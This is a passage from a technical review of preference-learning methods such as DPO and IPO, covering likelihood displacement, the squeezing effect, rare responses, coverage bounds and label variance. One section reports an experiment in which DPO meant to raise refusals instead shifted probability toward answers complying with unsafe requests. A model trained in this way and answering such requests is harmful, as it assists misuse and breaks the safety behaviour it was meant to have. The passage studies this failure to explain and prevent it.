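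*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a finite target can also be too small, because a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected response a higher probability if the reference model favours it strongly enough. At τ = 0.1, the target is 5, so a rejected response that starts out e⁸ ≈ 3,000 times as likely as the preferred one is still e³ ≈ 20 times as likely at zero loss.

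Jiang and colleagues point out that IPO determines the gap between the two log-ratios but not their level. With τ = 0.5 and a single label for B over A, the target gap is 1. All three trained policies in the table then have zero IPO loss, including those that put probability 0.91 on C or D.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that their loss has a unique minimum when the data cover every response the reference model can produce. Their appendix shows that if one of three equally likely responses never appears in the comparisons, infinitely many policies minimise the loss. Finite targets therefore solve the problem of deterministic labels but not that of a disconnected graph.

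### Falling probabilities of preferred responses

The common shift matters because training often moves the level of the log-ratios away from zero. In many DPO runs, as in the earlier one on Reddit summaries, both responses become less likely while the margin between them grows. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, credit Pal and colleagues (2024), among others, with early reports of this, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that describe it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same pattern for Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained on Anthropic's preference data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also finds it on held-out test pairs, so it isn't limited to the training responses.

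*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the effect likelihood displacement and defines it as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The lost probability has to go to other responses. The paper calls displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred ones, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

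In their simplest experiment, a model answered with one token whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Before | After | Examples of tokens that gained |
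|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |

When the two responses had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to variants of the preferred token, which is benign. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning, so training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it output "Yes".

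Displacement occurs in these results even with one prompt and one token per response, so it doesn't require conflicts between training examples or interactions between the tokens of a long response. It doesn't require preliminary fine-tuning either. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used that fine-tuning to explain falling implicit rewards, but Razin and colleagues found similar falls in base models without it.

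In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement could make a model less safe. They took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable to answers. If both responses were refusals or both were answers, a reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on test prompts.

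For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so these pairs resembled "No" against "Never". Training lowered the probabilities of both refusals and shifted some of that probability to answers that complied with the unsafe request. Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained separately on pairs of two non-refusals.

### How shared parameters cause displacement

A policy with a separate score for each response wouldn't behave this way. With one pair, a gradient step raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the other scores unchanged, so the preferred response's probability always rises. If judges compare only A and B and prefer B 73% of the time, training from the reference model ends at about 0.304 for A, 0.496 for B, 0.199 for C and 0.001 for D. Infinitely many other policies fit the comparisons equally well,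 but gradient descent reaches this one, in which the probabilities of C and D barely change.

A compatible result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) is that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true win rate exceeds the win rate that the current policy implies. With one pair and one label, the preferred response's observed win rate is 1, which always exceeds the implied rate.

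A language model scores a token by taking the inner product of the hidden representation of the text so far and the token's output vector. Training changes the hidden representation as well as the output vectors, and changing the representation changes the scores of all tokens at once. A gradient step that raises the score of "No" relative to "Never" moves the representation in the direction of the output vector for "No" minus the output vector for "Never".

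Suppose the output vectors have two components and are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No" and (−1.5, 0.5) for "Never". The step direction is (0.5, −0.5). A step of size 1 changes each score by the inner product of its output vector with this direction, which is +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −1 for "Never". "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. If the probabilities start at 0.10 for "Yes", 0.85 for "No" and 0.05 for "Never", four such steps change them to about 0.86, 0.13 and 0.001. The log-ratio of "No" is now 2 higher than that of "Never", so the DPO loss has fallen.

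Razin and colleagues generalise this example. For one-token responses, displacement is greater when the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens point in more similar directions, and when the vectors of other likely tokens align more with the difference between those two vectors. For longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden representations at each token. Razin and colleagues summarise this dependence in a score called CHES. It is the inner product of the summed hidden representations of the preferred response and those of the rejected one, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum.

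To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses' log-probabilities fell, though they rose on the lowest-scoring pairs. Pal and colleagues had suggested another measure of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, but it didn't predict displacement in this test.

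Fisch and colleagues analyse an even simpler model with shared parameters, in which each word has the same probability in every position. Suppose that the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "sat" and "dog", all equally likely at first, and that "the cat sat" is preferred to "the dog sat". The responses differ in only one word, so DPO raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". The probability of "the cat sat" rises from 0.016 to 0.021 when each score has moved by 1, but falls to 0.002 when each has moved by 3. By then, "cat cat cat" has a probability of 0.75, because raising the probability of "cat" has also lowered those of "the" and "sat". Real language models take word order into account, but the example shows how reinforcing the feature that distinguishes two similar responses can make the features they share less likely.

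### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland describe another mechanism, which they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the log-probability of a single token, the softmax gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these tokens gains the most, which can reduce the probability of tokens that training was not intended to lower.

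Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.049 and 0.001. If training pushes down the least likely token with a step of size 2, the first token rises to 0.98 and the middle two fall to about 0.01 each. If it pushes down the most likely token instead, that token falls to 0.87 and the others rise. The effect is therefore worst when the model was already unlikely to produce the rejected response.

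If the preferred and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, the upward push on one cancels this part of the downward push on the other. After the first token where two responses differ, their contexts differ too, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Ren and Sutherland caution that this makes the effect more complicated in full DPO training. In their runs, none of the responses they tracked became more likely during DPO, including responses similar to the preferred ones. They infer that the probability went to whatever was already most likely under the model, which could explain why some trained models repeat phrases.

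Later analyses agree on the role of the rejected response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm in the loss amplifies the rejected response's effect, even when training raises the preferred response's probability as intended. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives conditions under which one DPO step moves probability to a third response, and finds that responses with a high initial probability are the most likely to gain it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to updates that lower the probability of rejected responses and grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply.

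### Is real training milder than the theory?

The theorems of Fisch and colleagues describe policies with one parameter per response at the exact minimum of the loss. Real language models share parameters across responses, so training on judged responses also changes the probabilities of unjudged ones. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps, long before the margins become infinite. These differences could make the problems much milder in practice.

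Displacement often seems to be benign. In a test by Fisch and colleagues on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a judge model preferred the DPO-trained model's responses 64.2% of the time and those of the model before DPO 34.8% of the time. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has improved many models' general performance. Displacement doesn't always occur, either. In the refusal experiment, DPO on a different set of human-labeled responses from a range of other models raised the probability of the preferred responses and didn't reduce refusals.

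However, the measurements don't support the idea that shared parameters are a safeguard in themselves. With one pair and a separate score for each response, the preferred response could only have become more likely. In Llama-3-8B, where responses share parameters, the probability of the preferred response, "Yes", fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Sharing parameters replaces the free constants with definite values, but those values depend on the model's internal representations as well as on the labels. They may be harmless for one pair and harmful for another in the same dataset.

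Early stopping works better against infinite margins than against displacement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as a standard way to limit overfitting. It can also help with displacement. In the "cat" example, stopping early enough would have left the preferred sentence more likely than at the start. But Fisch and colleagues point out that the right time to stop differs between pairs. Preferred responses that closely resemble the rejected ones lose probability sooner, so if training stops early enough to prevent this, the model may learn too little from pairs whose responses are clearly different. Nor can we tell when to stop from the loss, because it was still falling in the runs that made Gemma and Llama refuse less often.

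## Responses the reference model almost never produces

Responses that the reference model almost never produces add to the problem of too few comparisons. They raise four separate difficulties, which papers on off-policy pairs often treat as one. First, these responses seldom appear in samples. Second, errors in their rewards have large effects on the policy. Third, the gradient can fade long before the policy starts to produce them. Fourth, even the optimal policy may rarely produce them.

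Every long response has a tiny probability, so a response can be called rare only relative to a benchmark. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) calls a response on-policy if its reference probability exceeds a small threshold. For text, a fixed threshold mostly separates short responses from long ones, so comparing a response with typical samples of the same length is more informative. Suppose a model's own 50-token responses to a prompt have log-probabilities of about −50, and a person writes a 50-token response with a log-probability of −200. The human-written response is then about e¹⁵⁰ times less likely than a typical sample.

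### Few observations

If developers draw both responses in each of n pairs from the reference model, a response with probability ε appears 2nε times on average. In the example with four responses, D has a probability of 0.001, so 500 pairs for that prompt contain D once on average and don't contain it at all 37% of the time. With the usual single pair per prompt, the chance of seeing D is 0.2%. The human-written response would not appear in any feasible number of samples.

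The same formula applies to kinds of response. If one response in 1,000 admits to being unsure, 50,000 pairs on different prompts contain about 100 such responses, and a model with shared parameters can learn from all of them. Off-policy pairs avoid the shortage because developers can add rare responses to the data directly.

### Amplified errors

In the Gibbs formula, overestimating a response's reward by 1 multiplies its unnormalised probability by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Suppose D's true reward is 1, the same as A's, instead of 3. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then produces D about once in 7 million responses. If a reward model's estimate for D is 1 too high, this rises to 1 in 300, and if the estimate is 2 too high, to 98.7% of responses.

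The KL penalty gives some protection against overestimated rewards. At β = 0.1, an overestimate of 1 offsets a deficit of only 10 in log-probability, so the human-written response would still have negligible probability. But a reward model may overrate every response that contains a certain phrase, and then the protection depends on the total reference probability of all those responses.

The same factor applies to errors in DPO's implicit reward, and these errors can be larger for rare responses. No probability can exceed 1, so an implicit reward can't exceed −β · log π_ref(y|x). At β = 0.1, this limit is 0.07 for A but 20 for the human-written response.

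### Early saturation

Suppose the data contain a pair in which the human-written response is preferred to one of the model's own. Training at β = 0.1 raises the preferred response's log-probability by 50 and leaves the rejected response's unchanged. The margin is now 5, and the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. Yet the preferred response still has a probability of e⁻¹⁵⁰, so the policy would produce it about once in 10⁶⁵ samples. To become as likely as a typical sample, it would need a margin of 15, where the gradient weight is 3 × 10⁻⁷.

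A response that starts at a log-probability of −20 can't saturate the weight this way. It can rise by at most 20, which gives a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.12. A smaller β also delays saturation. At β = 0.01, the rise of 50 gives a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38.

The margin can grow even if the preferred response becomes no more likely. If the rejected response's log-probability falls by 50 instead, the margin is again 5. *Gradient-Gated DPO* points out that strongly suppressing the rejected response therefore stops learning on both.

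### Rarity under the optimal policy

Saturation is premature only if the true reward gap is larger than the margin. If judges would prefer the human-written response 99.3% of the time, a margin of 5 is correct, and the optimal policy also produces that response about e⁵⁰ times as often as the reference model does, which is still almost never. For the optimal policy to produce it as often as a typical sample, its reward would have to be 15 higher than the sample's, and judges would have to prefer it to the sample about 3.3 million times as often as the reverse. Response D is a milder case. It has the highest reward of the four, but at β = 1 the optimal policy produces it only once in 190 responses.

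More data and a smaller β affect the four difficulties differently.

| Difficulty | More pairs from the reference model | A smaller β |
|---|---|---|
| Few observations | Help, unless the response is too rare to appear | Makes no difference |
| Amplified errors | Help if they include similar responses | Makes them worse |
| Early saturation | Make little difference | Delays it |
| Rarity under the optimal policy | Make no difference | Reduces it for high-reward responses |

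### Does the gradient vanish as the reference probability falls?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *P2-DPO* that DPO can't learn from a preferred response that the reference model would almost never produce. They work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In their argument, the implicit reward β · log(π/π_ref) goes to infinity as π_ref goes to zero, which drives the pair's gradient weight to zero.

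The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the ratio π/π_ref is exactly 1 for every response, however unlikely. A smaller π_ref would raise the ratio if π stayed fixed, but at the start of training π is equally small. The weight at the first step is therefore one half for every pair, even if the preferred response has a reference probability of e⁻²⁰⁰. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also derives the weight of one half.

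As Yang, Luo and colleagues correctly describe, the weight falls only after the first update, as the implicit reward grows while the response remains too unlikely to sample. This growth can be fast. With two possible tokens, each with its own adjustable score, a small gradient step raises a token's log-probability in proportion to 2(1 − p)², where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.02 at p = 0.9 and 1.92 at p = 0.02, so the rare token's log-probability rises 96 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that the weight can collapse on such pairs, but the collapse happens during training and is not caused by the small reference probability alone.

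Both papers also argue from the KL penalty. If the policy gives positive probability to a response whose reference probability approaches zero, the divergence goes to infinity, so they conclude that no policy trained on this objective can learn the response. But the divergence is finite when the reference probability is small but nonzero. Raising the human-written response's probability from e⁻²⁰⁰ to 1% adds about 1.95 to the divergence, which lowers the objective by about 0.2 at β = 0.1. The optimal policy would give the response that much probability only if its reward were about 20 higher than the others', so the conclusion is reasonable for the optimal policy. It doesn't apply to DPO training, because the DPO loss has no separate KL penalty and, with a single label, keeps falling as the margin grows.

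### Evidence from vision-language models

Yang, Luo and colleagues tested their explanation on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. The model described images, GPT-4V corrected false statements in the descriptions with as few edits as possible, and the corrected versions became the preferred responses. DPO hardly changed the average log-probability per token of 200 heavily corrected responses.

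Their method, OPA-DPO, first fine-tunes the model on the corrected responses and the dataset's own good responses, then uses the result as both the starting policy and the reference model for preference training. The fine-tuning made the corrected responses much more likely. The table gives the percentage of image descriptions with false content on the AMBER benchmark after training on 4,800 examples.

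| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| Preference training only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Both | 11.6 | 12.8 |

Combining fine-tuning with preference training lowered the rate most for both models. For the smaller model, the two steps lowered it by 11.5 and 12.1 points separately and by 23.1 together. That is about the sum, so these results don't show that fine-tuning made the preference training more effective. For the larger model, the separate reductions were 10.4 and 4.3 points and the combined reduction was 19.0, more than their sum, which suggests that fine-tuning helped the later training.

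The smaller model also improved by 12 points with preference training alone, even though the corrected responses hardly became more likely. A pair can evidently be useful without making its preferred response likely, perhaps because training makes the false statements in the rejected response less likely. However, after both steps, the smaller model's descriptions mentioned 47.9% of the annotated objects, down from 51.6%.

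Preference training moved the model little, as measured by average KL divergence per token on the corrected responses. Without the fine-tuning, it moved the smaller model by 0.039. With the fine-tuning, most of the movement came from this supervised step, which moved the model by 0.276. Preference training then moved it by 0.025 from that new starting point.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit for text. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on a dataset of safety preferences, and 55.4% of its responses were safe. When they fine-tuned the reference model on safe responses from the same dataset before running DPO, the share of safe responses rose to 71.8%. Some of this gain may come directly from the fine-tuning.

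P²-DPO avoids outside corrections by having the model generate both responses. In one type of pair, the model generates the preferred response from the image plus an enlarged crop of the relevant area, and the rejected response from the image with that area partly erased. In the other type, it generates the rejected response from an image with added noise. The preferred responses were likely given the original image, although generating a response from different input doesn't guarantee this. The reference model's average perplexity on them was 1.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.57 per token.

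Zhang and colleagues compared sources of pairs using a metric called implicit preference strength. A large negative value indicates a wide gap between a pair and the base model. Human-corrected pairs from the RLHF-V dataset averaged −58.5, while self-generated pairs averaged 12.4 if crop-based and 45.6 if noise-based. But the values varied widely. The human-corrected pairs had a standard deviation of 147, and 44% of the noise-based pairs had negative values. The metric describes the pairs before training, so it can't show that the gradient vanishes.

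The benchmark results don't isolate the effect of the pairs' source either. On AMBER, P²-DPO reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of false content from 36.4% to 26.7%, while ordinary DPO on the human-corrected pairs reduced it only to 34.5%. But P²-DPO also changes the loss, adding a term that rewards the model for being more confident in the preferred response when the relevant detail is visible. In a separate test of the components, removing this term raised the full method's rate from 29.3% to 33.1%. Much of the advantage over ordinary DPO may therefore come from the changed loss.

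### When the optimal policy favours the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, object to DPO on different grounds. Because the optimal policy balances reward against the reference model's probabilities, it may still produce the rejected response more often than the preferred one. This happens when

log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] < −[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/β

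They claim that DPO and two-stage RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the optimal policy favours the preferred response in every pair.

Responses D and B are a counterexample. D's reward is 1 higher, but the reference model produces B 300 times as often, so at β = 1 the left side of the inequality is −5.7 and the right side is −1. Suppose that many judges compare the two and 73% prefer D. The average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1, where

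π(D)/π(B) = e × 0.001/0.3 ≈ 0.009

The optimal RLHF policy also produces B 110 times as often as D, so the two methods agree on this pair. DPO's derivation replaces a reward gap with a difference between two log-ratios, and that step is valid whichever response the policy produces more often.

The paper concedes in its appendix that the substitution holds whatever the sign. It bases the claim instead on where DPO ends up. The loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whereas the ratio of their probabilities under RLHF's optimal policy is finite. This is true with a single label per pair, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues and Fisch and colleagues had already shown. But the cause is the deterministic label, not the reference model's preference, because the same thing happens when the optimal policy favours the preferred response.

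A low DPO loss doesn't mean the policy produces the preferred response more often, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call a related effect premature satisfaction. In their example, the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability 3 lower than the rejected one, and training has narrowed the gap to 1. At β = 1, the margin is already 2 and the gradient weight is 0.12, although the policy still favours the rejected response. At β = 0.1, the weight would be 0.45, so a gap of 3 would hardly matter.

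Deficits in real data can be much larger. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that the difference in reference log-probability between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.7. If the preferred response starts with a log-probability 47 lower than the other's, then by the time the policy makes the two equally likely, the margin at β = 0.1 is 4.7 and the gradient weight is 0.009.

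They calculated that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition at β = 0.1. Their reward gaps averaged only 0.02. Under a Bradley-Terry model, judges would prefer the better response just 50.5% of the time at that gap, so the rewards may be on the wrong scale. The scale has little effect on the count, because reward gaps of 1 would still leave about 37% of pairs in violation if the log-probability differences are normally distributed. Yuan, Yu and colleagues also found that the reference model favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even when that model had already undergone another form of preference training.

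A policy may not need to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. A poor short answer can be more likely as an exact string than a good long one, but the policy may still produce good long answers far more often, because there are many more of them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also tested DPO with a bad reference model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it with DPO on the rest. Its length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for their own method, which adds a margin that the preferred response must exceed. DPO can therefore produce a bad policy when the reference model is bad. The KL-penalised objective would also keep the policy close to that reference model, so the result doesn't show that DPO and RLHF have different objectives.

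### Coverage

Coverage theory makes precise how errors on rare responses limit what DPO can guarantee. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study the case in which the reference model generated the pairs. They say that the data have global coverage if some constant C satisfies

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every policy π, prompt x and response y. One possible policy always produces y, so C can't be smaller than 1 divided by the lowest reference probability. In the example with four responses, C is 1,000. For 200-token texts from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is at least 10^940.

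Adding β · log Z(x) to DPO's implicit reward puts it on the same level as the true reward. Let s be the root-mean-square error of this adjusted reward over responses from the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that the DPO policy falls short of the optimal objective by at most a constant times C · s. The bound includes C because s weights each error by the response's reference probability, while the objective depends on how often the trained policy produces the response. An error of 5 on D alone gives s = 0.16, but a policy that always produced D would have an error of 5 on every response.

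Two-stage RLHF needs a weaker condition, called local coverage, which limits π/π_ref only for policies within a certain KL divergence K of the reference model. To show that RLHF stays within such a limit, Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward always lies between −R and R. The policy that maximises the penalised objective must do at least as well on it as the reference model, which pays no penalty. Its penalty β · KL therefore can't exceed its gain in average reward, which is at most 2R, so

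KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. The Gibbs formula also limits how much each response's probability can rise, to a factor of exp(2R/β), or about 485 million here. The human-written response, which has probability e⁻²⁰⁰ under the reference model, would stay below e⁻¹⁸⁰ however wrong the reward model's score for it was.

DPO's implicit reward has no such fixed limits. Developers can clip or normalise an explicit reward model's scores before using them to train the policy, but in DPO the score is the policy's own log-ratio. The theorem therefore reflects a real difference between the methods, though it gives little practical assurance about either. A factor of 485 million is far below 10^940, but multiplying a typical reward error by it still gives a bound too large to be useful. The result for RLHF also assumes that training finds the exact maximum of the penalised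 objective.

### Two counterexamples

Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail without global coverage even when it fits the reward almost perfectly. Suppose there are three responses and the reference model produces only the first two. Add a constant to the true rewards so that Z = 1, and let the implicit rewards of the first two responses both be too low by 0.01. At β = 0.1, the policy gives these two responses a total probability of exp(−0.1), or 0.905. The remaining 0.095 goes to the third response, which has a reference probability of 0, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is −∞. The DPO loss is still the same as for the optimal policy, because the two errors cancel in the margin.

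If the third response's reference probability were e⁻²⁰⁰ instead of 0, its share would add about 19 to the divergence, a penalty of 1.9 at β = 0.1. A reward error of 0.01 would then cause a finite but still large loss.

Xu and colleagues give a simpler case, in which the first response beats the second in the only comparison.

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
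| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Like the minimisers that Fisch and colleagues describe, the policy in the middle row never produces the rejected response but sometimes produces the preferred one. Two-stage RLHF cannot produce the third response, because its reference probability is 0. The conclusion drawn from this example is that the policies two-stage RLHF can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

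The two sets differ only if a reference probability is exactly zero. If every reference probability is positive, any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, and an unrestricted reward model could learn that reward from the same pairs. Two-stage RLHF could then also reach a policy that mostly produces the third response. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on their counterexample too if the learned reward for an unseen response could grow without limit. RLHF's practical advantage comes from using bounded, regularised reward models and applying the KL penalty to fresh samples.

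Xu and colleagues tested the idea using small neural networks, with 8 prompts, 8 possible responses, and preference pairs that covered only some of the responses. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

Larger DPO runs can also move far from the reference model. On summaries of Reddit posts, limited to 53 tokens, Song and colleagues measured KL divergences of 45 for a DPO model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69 for one with 2.8 billion. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples reduced these to 27 and 49.

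Song and colleagues argue that when responses share features, DPO can correctly raise the probability of the best response even if it is absent from the data and both judged responses become less likely. Suppose three equally likely responses have politeness scores of 1, 2 and 3, and judges prefer the second to the first. Training can adjust only the weight on politeness. Once it has made each extra point multiply a response's relative probability by e, the three probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The change helps if judges would also prefer the third response, and does harm if they would find it obsequious. If the third response had started at 0.001, with the other two sharing the rest equally, the same change in weight would have raised it only to 0.004.

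### Exact zeros

The zero probabilities in these counterexamples can arise in practice from truncated sampling and from rounding, even though softmax gives every token a positive probability in exact arithmetic.

Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens at each step and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Yang, Luo and colleagues used a combination of the two to generate responses. If truncation removes 5% of the probability at each position of a 200-token response, a sample from the full model avoids all the removed tokens with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Truncated sampling therefore can't produce almost all of the responses that the full model would, however many pairs are collected.

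Truncated sampling, such as top-p, leaves the log-ratios finite because the DPO loss normally uses the full model's probabilities. But the pairs then come from a narrower distribution than π_ref and include no direct comparisons involving the responses that truncation removes. Truncation can also hide errors after training. If DPO has moved probability to unlikely tokens, top-p sampling may never produce them, but sampling from the full model will.

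Software that computes a probability before taking its logarithm can round the probability to 0, which makes the logarithm −∞. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token's probability rounds to 0 when its score is more than about 104 below the highest. In the 16-bit half-precision format, a gap of about 17 is enough. The log-probability stays finite if the code computes it directly, as the token's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all scores.

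If both models return −∞ for a response, the log-ratio is undefined, and the resulting NaN can corrupt the update for the whole batch. If only the reference model returns −∞ for a preferred response, perhaps because a program saved its log-probabilities after truncation, the log-ratio is +∞ and the gradient weight is exactly 0. The pair then has no effect on training, as Zhang and colleagues predict, but the cause is a bug in the code.

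## How the choice of pairs changes the fitted log-ratios

The fitted log-ratios depend on which pairs are in the data because labels are scarce and the policy's parameters are shared across responses. With unlimited comparisons covering enough responses, and a policy that can express any distribution, DPO would reach the same policy whether the responses came from the reference model, another model or human writers.

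### When the source makes no difference

For one prompt, let w be the share of comparisons that go to a pair of responses, p the probability that judges prefer the first response in the pair, and m the margin in its favour. With unlimited labels, the loss is

L(π) = Σ w · [−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)]

where the sum runs over pairs. Each bracket is lowest when σ(m) = p, which means that the margin equals the true reward gap. The optimal RLHF policy π* has the right margin on every pair at once, so it minimises every term. The source of the responses affects only the weights w, and these don't change where the minimum is. If the compared pairs connect all the responses, no other policy reaches this minimum.

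In the example with four responses, DPO would still end at π* even if judges compared B with A a thousand times as often as D with B. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* reaches the same conclusion for any policy class that can represent the true reward.

The proof assumes that a judge's choice depends only on the two texts, so it does not apply when a developer automatically marks the stronger model's response as better.

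### How many labels a reward gap needs

Suppose judges label one pair n times. The share who prefer the first response has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The fitted gap is the log-odds of that share, and a small error in the share changes the log-odds by 1/[p(1 − p)] times as much. Multiplying the variance by the square of this factor gives

variance of the fitted gap ≈ 1/[n · p(1 − p)]

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error.

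| Preference p | True gap | Standard error with 100 labels | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 127 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2,525 |

The approximation is also poor at p = 0.99, because there is a 37% chance that all 100 labels agree, which would make the fitted gap infinite.

Lopsided pairs, such as a strong model's response against a weak model's, therefore show which response is better but not by how much. With five labels, the majority is wrong about 0.001% of the time at p = 0.99 and 13% of the time at p = 0.73. DPO also depends on the size of the gap. With 100 labels and β = 0.1, an estimate that is off by one standard error changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 10 at p = 0.73 and more than 20,000 at p = 0.99.

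Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, extend the formula to many items with randomly chosen opponents. The variance of an item's fitted reward is about 1 divided by the sum of n · p(1 − p) over its opponents. If p = 0.73 for every pair, ten labels against each of ten opponents give the same standard error, 0.23, as 100 labels against one opponent. They prove that maximum likelihood, which DPO uses, has the lowest possible squared error in the limit, so changing the fitting method couldn't make up for uninformative pairs. Their results require each item to have many opponents, but a response in a preference dataset usually has only one.

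Errors also add up along a chain of comparisons. If judges compare D with B, B with A and A with C, 100 times each, the fitted gap between D and C has a standard error of 0.39. Han and colleagues prove that in large, well-connected graphs the error in a fitted gap is approximately normal, with a variance equal to the effective resistance. Each compared pair has resistance 1/[n · p(1 − p)], which is higher when the win rate is lopsided. Adding 100 direct comparisons of D with C creates a second path in parallel with the chain and lowers the standard error to 0.30.

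A chain can still give a more precise estimate than a direct comparison when the gap is large. At p = 0.99, 100 direct labels give a standard error of 1.0. If judges instead compare each response 50 times with a third one halfway between them in quality, the standard error is 0.69. For a fixed number of labels, the most efficient steps have a gap of about 2.4, at which judges prefer the better response 92% of the time.

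### What a comparison adds when responses share parameters

With one label per pair and a separate parameter for each response, the fitted margins are infinite and the variance formula doesn't apply. A language model can do better because it pools the labels from many pairs. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive how much each pair then contributes. For a model that can represent the true reward, the information in one label is

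p(1 − p) · g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the first response's reward with respect to the model's parameters, minus the gradient of the second's. The more information the labels add up to, the smaller the errors in the parameters. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges should compare responses of similar quality, which makes p(1 − p) large, but with very different gradients. Two nearly identical answers satisfy only the first condition, and comparing them adds almost nothing.

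The two conditions can conflict. Suppose the reward is a weight times a politeness score, the true weight is 1, and training estimates it from 100 labels. Responses of equal quality are then equally polite, so comparing them gives no information about the weight. The standard error of the estimated weight is 0.41 when the scores in each pair differ by 0.5, 0.15 when they differ by 2.4, and 0.34 when they differ by 6. The best pairs are again those in which judges prefer one response about 92% of the time, so collecting only the closest pairs or only the most clear-cut ones makes the estimate less precise.

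### When the policy can't fit every pair

If the policy can't represent the true reward, the fit depends on how often judges compared each pair, and collecting more labels doesn't change that. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* illustrates this with three responses and a policy that has one parameter, θ.

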